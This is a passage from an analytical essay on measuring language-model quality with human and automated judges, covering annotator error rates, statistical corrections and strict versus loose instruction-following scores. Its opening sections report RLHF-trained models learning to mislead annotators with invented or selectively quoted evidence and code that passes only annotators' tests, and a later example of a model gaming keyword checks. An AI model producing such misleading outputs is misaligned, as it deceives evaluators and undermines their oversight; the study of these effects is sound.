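Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. The sampling method implies about 100 such questions at most. With that many, each rate is uncertain by about 10 points either way, but a rise of 24 points is about 3.5 standard errors.

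In the first row, the annotators ended up wrong more than half the time. The acceptance ratio reflects only part of this decline, because wrong verdicts rose by 15.6 points while acceptance rose by only 6.0. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, annotators wrongly accepted another 10.8 outputs in every 100 and wrongly rejected another 4.8, so they also became worse at recognising correct answers.

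Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the higher error rate on the trained version. The reading annotators used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained one (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of annotators in the two reading setups and for nine of the ten programmers.

The annotators' comments suggest that before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant, while afterwards they were more consistent and backed by invented or selectively quoted evidence. Its programs also seem to have become harder to read, which left annotators more dependent on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, the program written before training was clearly organised and passed 58.3% of the official tests, and annotators easily found its mistake. The program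 written after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the annotators' own.

These rates come from people working in a hurry. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so someone with three minutes must search for the relevant part. Annotators with more time would probably do better, but large evaluations rarely give them much. At three minutes per output, a *MUFFIN* volunteer with 1,600 outputs would have needed 80 hours, although many of those instances were much shorter. The models in the experiment had only 7 billion parameters and are now obsolete, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

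### A dispute about the training

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which later appeared in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran its code for one of the reading setups, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

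They traced this to missing information. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

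Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but this time they gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. They conclude that the effects originally reported are probably much too large, though they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

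In a follow-up test, they reintroduced the missing-information problem but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. This suggests that changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove the pattern, although the critique attributes it entirely to the missing information.

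Wen's group replied that the limits were deliberate. They argued that real annotators don't have time to check a long text either, and that the judges in some earlier research hadn't seen the whole text. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other ways of checking an argument, and that the restriction is never mentioned in the paper. The reply is a reasonable defence of a reward model with limited information, but it is less convincing about the shortened passages, because a model can't learn to answer correctly from text it isn't given.

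The dispute is about why the trained models were so misleading, and it mostly doesn't affect the human error rates. The annotators had the full passage, judged real outputs and accepted 65.1% of the wrong ones in the task-specific setup. Chandna's group didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody has confirmed or contradicted those figures. The experiment still shows that two equally accurate models can have very different false acceptance rates. It is poor evidence of how large that difference usually is, and the difference may well be smaller with ordinary training.

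### Confident wording

A model's tone may also affect how many of its errors annotators notice. Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the outputs. The researchers labelled a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes outputs in which the model refused to answer.

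| Style requested | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the assertive outputs that contained errors, compared with 21% for the normal style and 57% for the cautious style. If every output without a marked error is accepted as correct, 97.8% of assertive outputs and 92.9% of cautious ones count as error-free. By the researchers' labels, the assertive style has the lower share, at 75.4% compared with 87.5% for the cautious style.

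The reversal is less certain than the workers' general tendency to miss errors. The researchers had only about 60 labelled outputs per style, and their rates are based on 6 to 14 errors each, so the difference between their rates for the two styles could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so the styles differed in more than tone.

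The workers' verdicts also seem to have followed their general impression of an output. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response written for a different request. Workers marked more factual errors in these responses, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Agreement between workers on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which the researchers call good, so people can evidently agree fairly well while missing most of the errors.

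### Experts and planted errors

Experts miss errors too, even when warned. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had told them the system could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberately false.

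The study had 26 usable planted errors, each at least two points away from the system's original score and detectable from the video. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were close to correct.

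In an acceptance study, these results would be a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of up to 56%. The second figure is an upper limit because it includes experts who gave a neutral 3. It also depends heavily on how large an error the researchers planted. Experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

The test concerns scores given to videos, so it doesn't establish how often experts accept a current model's wrong answers to ordinary instructions. But all 12 experts in the study missed a factual mistake in a biology video, which placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis instead of before meiosis begins. When scoring alone, they all rated the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented on lacking the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. The experts specialized in teaching,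 and judging this explanation required expertise in biology.

### What unequal error rates do to a comparison

The effect on an acceptance ratio follows from the same formula as before. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and annotators reject 20% of the correct outputs from both. Suppose also that the false acceptance rates are 41.0% and 65.1%, as in Wen's first reading setup. In every 100 outputs:

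| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct outputs accepted | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20.5 of 50 | 32.6 of 50 |
| Acceptance ratio | 60.5% | 72.6% |

Model B appears to be 12 points better. With 200 outputs per model, the gap is 2.6 standard errors, so an evaluator would call it statistically significant. Having the same people judge both models wouldn't remove the gap, because the outputs themselves cause it.

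The 20% is an assumption, and the annotators on Wen's reading task probably rejected more correct outputs than that. They also rejected more of them after training, so the acceptance ratio on that task rose by 6 points instead of 12.

### Correcting the ratio with known answers

An evaluator can estimate the false acceptance rate *f* and the false rejection rate *r* by mixing in outputs that an answer key or a program has already checked, without telling the annotators which ones they are. In the example, the Rogan–Gladen correction then gives the right answer for both models:

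Model A: (0.605 − 0.410) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.410) = 0.195 / 0.390 = 50%

Model B: (0.7255 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.651) = 0.0745 / 0.149 = 50%

The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is the share of correct outputs that annotators accept minus the share of wrong outputs they accept. It measures how well they tell the two apart. Perfect annotators have a *J* of 1, and those who accept correct and wrong outputs equally often have a *J* of 0. Dividing by *J* also magnifies sampling error. If the acceptance ratio is off by one point, the corrected figure is off by 2.6 points for Model A and 6.7 for Model B.

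The error rates are estimates too, and Lee and colleagues give a standard error that includes their uncertainty:

SE = √[*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / *J*

Here *A* is the acceptance ratio among *n* judged outputs, *p* is the corrected share, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of known wrong and known correct outputs. The table applies this to a model that is right half the time, with 200 judged outputs and another 100 known outputs, 50 wrong and 50 correct. The last column is for a different method, explained below.

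| *r* | *f* | *J* | Standard error after correction | Standard error of the combined estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 4.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 10% | 30% | 0.60 | 8.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 20% | 41.0% | 0.39 | 14.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 20% | 65.1% | 0.149 | 36.3 points | 5.0 points |

In the last row, the 95% interval would cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%, so a single evaluation would provide almost no information, even though the correction is right on average.

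If the 100 known outputs are a random sample of the model's work, an evaluator could ignore the annotators and report the share of those outputs that is correct. The standard error would be 5.0 points, which is smaller than that of the corrected ratio in every row but the first. With moderately accurate annotators, correcting 200 human verdicts in this way therefore gives a less precise estimate than using the 100 known outputs alone.

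A better method starts with the known outputs and uses the verdicts only to refine the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends a version called PPI++:

estimate = share correct among known outputs + λ × (acceptance ratio of the other outputs − acceptance ratio of the known outputs)

The weight λ is larger when annotators are accurate and approaches zero when they can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. At worst, therefore, the combined estimate is about as good as an estimate from the known outputs alone. Good annotators reduce the standard error from 5.0 to 3.4 points, while the poorest barely reduce it (last column of the table).

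The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the known outputs aren't typical of the rest, for example because a program can check only the easier tasks. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased in that case, as long as the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. That is a strong assumption for people, since an annotator's error rates may be very different on arithmetic and on legal advice.

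The correction also makes more sense when verdicts are cheap, as they are for the language-model judges that Lee's group had in mind. With unlimited verdicts from a judge who errs 5% of the time in each direction, a 95% interval 10 points wide requires about 90 outputs whose correctness is already known, compared with about 384 if outputs are checked directly. At error rates of 10% and 30%, the correction requires about 640 known outputs, which is more than direct checking requires.

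Evaluators can make better use of a fixed number of known outputs by choosing how many are correct and how many are wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind, roughly estimating the two error rates, and then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. For a weak model, that is usually the wrong outputs. These should be the model's own mistakes where possible, since the *EduPanel* results suggest that invented errors can be much easier or harder to catch depending on their size.

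### One model's error rates applied to another

To save work, an evaluator might measure the error rates on one model and use them to correct every model's ratio. In the example, applying Model A's rates to Model B gives (0.7255 − 0.410) / 0.390, or 81%, for a model that is right half the time. The correction increases the false gap between the models from 12 points to 31.

Combining known outputs from both models is even worse. The average false acceptance rate is then about 53%, which gives corrected shares of 28% for Model A and 72% for Model B. The average of these shares is right, but the gap between them grows to 45 points.

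Fiedler found the same problem in real data, using language models as judges. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19 to 49), which made the wrong conclusion look more certain. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

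When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the corrected gap was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The PPI++ estimate of the gap was 14.9 points, which was in the right direction but too large.

Checking that *J* is similar for both models helps, but doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and *J* for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when *J* is low or differs between models.

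*J* can be negative. In Wen's first reading setup, 58.5% of annotators' verdicts on the trained model were wrong, and annotators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers. If half of the model's answers were correct, annotators accepted only about 48% of the correct ones. This estimate is rough because the two published rates come from different sets of questions. If it is close to the truth, annotators accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, and a more accurate model of this kind would have had a lower acceptance ratio.

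## Strict rules for length, format and other explicit requirements

*MUFFIN*'s strict criterion is that one broken requirement is enough to reject a correct answer. Annotators who apply such a rule soon find cases it doesn't settle.

### What counts as breaking a requirement

People count words differently. "State-of-the-art" is one word if only spaces separate words and four if hyphens do too. If an output opens with "Certainly, here is a summary:", the annotator has to decide whether those five words count towards the limit. Annotators also have to decide whether a word like "sunlight" breaks a ban on "light".

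Approximate limits need a margin, and the choice of margin can greatly affect how many answers are accepted. Suppose a model is asked for "about 100 words" and the lengths of its answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 112 words and a standard deviation of 8. If annotators allow a margin of 10%, about 40% of the answers are acceptable in length, but if they allow 20%, about 84% are.

Evaluators should write down how to count length and how much deviation to allow before anyone reads the outputs, because someone who sets the margin afterwards may choose one that suits a favoured model. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) told their annotators that even a minor deviation breaks a requirement. If an instruction asks for ten hotel reviews of one sentence each, a single two-sentence review fails that requirement. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it treats one slip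 the same as ten, and annotators still need to know whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two.

### One instruction and four outputs

Consider the instruction "Explain why the daytime sky is blue. Use one sentence and at most 15 words, and do not use the word 'light'." It has three explicit requirements. Four models answer it, and a lenient annotator judges only whether the explanation is right:

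| Model | Output | Explanation | Requirements met | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Air molecules redirect the sun's shorter, bluer wavelengths across the whole sky. | Right | 3 of 3 | Accept | Accept |
| B | Air molecules redirect short blue wavelengths far more than long red ones, so blue reaches us from every direction. | Right | 2 of 3 (19 words) | Reject | Accept |
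| C | The sky is blue because it reflects the colour of the oceans. | Wrong | 3 of 3 | Reject | Reject |
| D | Sunlight contains every colour. Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light, so blue light reaches our eyes from all over the sky. | Right | 0 of 3 | Reject | Accept |

Under the strict criterion, Model A is first and the other three tie. Under the lenient criterion, A, B and D tie for first and C is last. By the share of requirements met, A and C tie for first and D is last. C ranks this high because the measure does not penalize its wrong explanation.

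### Requirements that a program can check

A program can count words much more easily than a person can. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of requirement that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences, a forbidden keyword, a set number of bullet points or a ban on commas. Each of the 541 prompts contains at least one such requirement.

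For the strict score, the program checks the output exactly as the model wrote it, so an output can fail for a trivial reason. For example, an email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" fails if the model puts the last sentence in bold, because the asterisks that mark bold type break the match.

For the loose score, the program also tries removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, alone and in every combination. That makes eight versions, including the original, and the output passes if any of them does. An opening courtesy on its own line therefore doesn't make an output fail. Some real violations can also pass, since an output that is too long may meet the limit once the program drops its first line, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict score.

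Their results for two models, both now obsolete, show how much each choice matters:

| | Every requirement in the prompt met, strict | Every requirement met, loose | Share of requirements met, strict | Share met, loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

Loose scoring changed only about 13 of GPT-4's 541 outputs and 21 of PaLM 2's from fail to pass, so bold type and greetings didn't cause most of the failures. Scores depended more on whether an output had to meet every requirement or got credit for each one it met.

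IFEval doesn't measure whether an answer is right. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and an answer that named the wrong person would pass if it was short enough. Automated checking also still requires human judgement about margins. One of the 25 instruction types asks for "around" a given number of words, and somebody has to decide what range the program will accept.

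By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models too narrowly on its 25 types of requirement. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of requirement, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Part of the drop must be due to difficulty, since the team deliberately included hard requirements, but it also suggests that a high IFEval score is weak evidence that a model can follow unfamiliar requirements.

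Work from 2026 still uses the distinction between strict and loose scores. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, adds a rule about implicit requirements. An output that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language scores zero, even if it meets every explicit requirement.

Length is still a common problem. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system for answering clinical questions and counts the constraints the system broke on its first attempts. Word-count violations made up 75% of 129 errors during development and 95% of 177 errors on the test set. The submitted answers averaged 73 words, compared with 74 for the clinicians' answers, so the problem was evidently fixable.

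### Whether people notice violations

There is little direct evidence on how often annotators notice a broken length limit without a word counter. Few people could tell a 108-word output from a 98-word one by eye, and someone with hundreds of outputs to read is unlikely to count the words in each.

Hosking and colleagues come closest to testing this. They asked crowd workers whether each output broke any formatting or length requirement in the prompt, and compared the workers' answers with their own. The workers reported more such errors than the researchers in three of the five writing styles, and about as many in the other two. By contrast, the workers missed most of the factual errors.

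However, the researchers found only about six formatting errors in nearly 300 outputs, too few to estimate how many the workers overlooked. The totals could also match even if the workers had marked the wrong outputs. The workers also had some help, because the question mentioned formatting and length.

People can be more thorough than a language model when they have a list of requirements and enough time. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), annotators spent about two hours on 55 proposals, judged each requirement separately, and were told that violations can be subtle. Of the 486 requirements that a model had also judged, people marked 12.6% as not satisfied and the model marked 5.3%. In 21 cases, people found a clear violation where the model found none. This supports using a list, but it doesn't show how many violations the same people would have caught without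 one.

The simplest remedy is to show a word count beside every output. An evaluator can also use a program to judge the countable requirements and ask people only about the rest.

### Splitting an instruction into questions

InFoBench is built around such lists. It splits 500 instructions, 252 of them based on the *Self-Instruct* test, into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. For the instruction about hotel reviews, the questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether five are positive and five negative, and whether the closing summary has two sentences. A model's score is the share of "yes" answers.

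Qin and colleagues tested whether people agree more when they judge responses with a set of questions than with an overall score. Three experts judged five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. The researchers used each expert's scores to determine which of two responses was better or whether they tied. Agreement on these comparisons, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with the questions.

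That is a large improvement, but the order of the two steps may account for some of it. The experts always answered the questions second, after they had read and thought about every response. Qin and colleagues chose this order so that the questions wouldn't influence the overall scores. To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the order, they would have needed another group that gave overall scores twice.

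People can also agree well about whole answers when the difference is clear. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lists human agreement rates for several sets of paired outputs. Annotators agreed on which output followed the instruction better for 90% and 95% of pairs in the two parts of LLMBar, whose creators had examined and edited the examples. For MTBench, which uses multi-turn conversations, the agreement rate was 81%. If both verdicts are equally common, 90% agreement is a kappa of 0.8, well above InFoBench's 0.532.

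But agreeing on which of two outputs is better doesn't settle whether either is acceptable. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports an attempt to use LLMBar to test programs that check compliance. LLMBar was unsuitable because the preferred output may still break a requirement, and the other output may meet them all.

Some annotators are unreliable even with a list of questions. Qin and colleagues found that the majority answer of three crowd workers matched the experts' answer on 84% of questions, while GPT-4's answer matched on 89%. When the researchers combined the workers' answers to decide which of two responses was better, only 52% of the results matched the experts'.

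Small errors add up in the same way under a strict criterion. If an annotator misjudges each requirement with probability *e*, independently of the others, an output that meets all *n* requirements gets through with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The table shows how often a fully compliant output would be accepted:

| Errors per requirement | 3 requirements | 7 requirements | 10 requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
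| 2% | 94% | 87% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| 16% (crowd workers) | 59% | 30% | 17% |

If annotators make errors on 5% of checks, independently of one another, they would reject about 30% of perfect outputs with seven requirements. The measured share of requirements met would fall only to 95%. Errors probably cluster on difficult outputs, which would lower the false rejection rate, but a long list still makes a strict verdict less reliable unless each check is very accurate.

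### All or nothing, or a share

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple request and adds one requirement at a time, up to five. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The paper reports a hard satisfaction rate, which is the share of outputs that meet every requirement, and a soft satisfaction rate, which is the share of individual requirements met.

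When given five requirements, a 2023 version of GPT-4 met 72.3% of the individual requirements (the soft rate), and 61.9% of its outputs met all five (the hard rate). If its failures had been independent, only about 20% of its outputs would have met all five. The failures must have been concentrated in relatively few outputs, so a reader can't calculate one rate from the other.

The two rates can also rank models differently. Averaged over all five levels, LLaMA2-Chat-13B beat Qwen-Chat-14B on the hard rate, 49.2% to 47.3%, but lost on the soft rate, 56.4% to 57.3%. These gaps are small enough to be noise, but we would also expect this reversal if LLaMA2-Chat-13B's mistakes were concentrated in fewer responses.

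Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the open-ended outputs, and compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 88% of cases when the researchers showed it how the instruction had been built up, one requirement at a time, and on 79% when they didn't. When GPT-4 instead scored each response's overall quality, and a score above 5 out of 10 counted as compliance, agreement was 67%. The experts agreed with one another on 85%. With 100 cases, the difference between 88% and 85% means little, but the overall quality score was clearly a poor guide to compliance.

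A compromise is to decide which requirements matter most. In *CFBench* (2024), an output that meets all its primary requirements scores 0.5 + 0.5*A*, where *A* is its average score on the secondary ones. The threshold for success, based on user feedback, is 0.8, so the output must also meet more than 60% of the secondary requirements. By this measure, o1-preview (2024) succeeded on 71.8% of instructions. It met 87.0% of individual requirements, but met all the requirements of an instruction only 63.4% of the time.

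Another option is to grade each requirement. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) labels each one as met, partly met or not met. This distinguishes a 103-word answer from a 300-word one when the limit is 100, but annotators need a rule for what counts as "partly met".

All-or-nothing rules keep the task simple for human annotators. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) describes a protocol for judging whether a source supports an output. Annotators answer yes-or-no questions about the complete text, and one unsupported passage fails the whole output. The paper acknowledges that some uses need more detail.

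### Requirements written by experts

More recent benchmarks use longer lists of criteria that people have written for each request. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 conversations, each with up to 20 criteria for the final response. In an example from the related training data, a user asks for hikes in the Ozarks. The response lists eight hikes in the right order, with times in the right format, but its headings are bold when they should also be italic and underlined. It meets six of seven criteria, so it would fail under the benchmark's rule that a response must meet all of them.

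In November 2025, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of conversations and Gemini 3 Pro in 74.7%. Newer models have since replaced both. These percentages understate how well the models handled ordinary requests, because the experts kept only prompts that a model had already failed.

A language model, o3-mini, checked whether responses met the criteria. Against a separate set of human verdicts, it had an F1 score of 0.72 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). With an average of six to ten criteria per conversation, it could easily fail a compliant response or miss the one criterion that a response broke. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring exact rates of compliance.

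He and colleagues also tried both kinds of scoring as a training reward. One model's score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1% when it was rewarded only for meeting every criterion, and to 53.6% when it received partial credit for each criterion it met. The researchers think the stricter reward encourages models to satisfy the whole request.

The evidence for this is mixed. The benchmark uses all-or-nothing scoring, which favours a model trained that way. The partial reward also did better on conversations with several turns, one of the three categories, by 64.4% to 56.4%.

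### Correct answers that checkers reject

When a program checks whether an answer is correct, it tends to err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers used to train models. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but they also rejected 7–14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42–65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these mistakes came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

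The results also depend on the checker's configuration. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the right answer. *MUFFIN*'s exact-match scores had a similar weakness, since they depended on answers having the expected form.

As with faulty reference answers, these errors matter most for strong models. One rule-based checker in the survey rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If a model were right 90% of the time, nearly half of the answers this checker rejected would be correct.

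Other checkers more often accept wrong answers than reject correct ones. Faulty code often passes its tests because they don't cover every case, and language models that judge answers tend to be lenient. On a set of mathematics problems, one such model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi found exceptions in both directions, and concluded that the pattern depends on what a checker tests and who built it.

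An evaluator with limited time can have people review mainly the outputs that a rule-based checker rejected, or the ones that a set of tests accepted. Reviewers still need to know the instruction. For example, "0.5" is correct when the reference is "1/2", but it fails a strict criterion if the user asked for a fraction.

### How a list changes the overall verdict

Checking an output against a list of errors can also change annotators' overall opinion of it. Hosking and colleagues asked two groups of crowd workers for overall scores, and had one group first check each output for listed errors, including broken formatting or length requirements. For almost every type of error, that group's overall scores followed the errors more closely than the other group's.

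The list may have changed the ranking too. Without it, Falcon 40B had the highest average score, 3.79 out of 5, just ahead of MPT 30B at 3.76. With it, Falcon fell to 3.66, while MPT barely changed, at 3.77. Workers had marked formatting errors in 5.0% of Falcon's outputs, the most for any source, and in 1.1% of MPT's, the fewest. But the score differences are small and Falcon also had more errors of other kinds, so formatting can't explain the whole change.

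Whether this influence is a problem depends on the study's purpose. If evaluators want to know how satisfied an ordinary user would be, annotators should give their overall verdict before they see any list, as the experts did for InFoBench. If evaluators want a strict verdict, a list helps annotators notice requirements they might otherwise overlook.

### Whether strictness rejects useful answers

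Critics of strict rules can point out that most people who asked for 100 words would use an excellent summary of 103. A strict annotator would reject it, just as they would a false summary. The acceptance ratio therefore reflects both compliance with the instructions and correctness, which is why Alpaca-GPT4's 11% on MMLU was hard to interpret.

One argument for strict rules is that users state requirements because they matter. A form may cut off everything after a certain number of characters, and a program that reads a model's output may stop working if a friendly sentence comes before the data. *FireBench* (2026) tests models on business uses of this kind, where an exact format or a fixed order is critical. A lenient annotator who accepts such a violation is guessing what the user would tolerate.

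Each side is right about some requirements, and it's often impossible to tell from the instruction alone which ones are flexible. The professional reviewers described earlier could tell because they knew how the work would be used. An annotator who doesn't know the purpose has to follow a general rule, and a strict rule at least leaves less to individual taste.

Too much emphasis on compliance can make answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tülu with rewards for meeting requirements that a program could check. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, the question was how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and the answer had to include certain keywords, highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The output repeated the keywords in bold over and over and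 never answered the question.

A program that checks only keywords and highlighting would accept this output, but a human annotator applying a strict criterion would reject it because the content must also be right. When the researchers added a reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6 and the IFEval score was still 86.1%, so the two aims are partly compatible.

If evaluators record content and compliance separately, as the *MUFFIN* study could have done, readers can apply their own standard. Someone with room for only 15 words would reject Model B's explanation of why the sky is blue, while someone who just wanted to understand why could accept both B's answer and D's.
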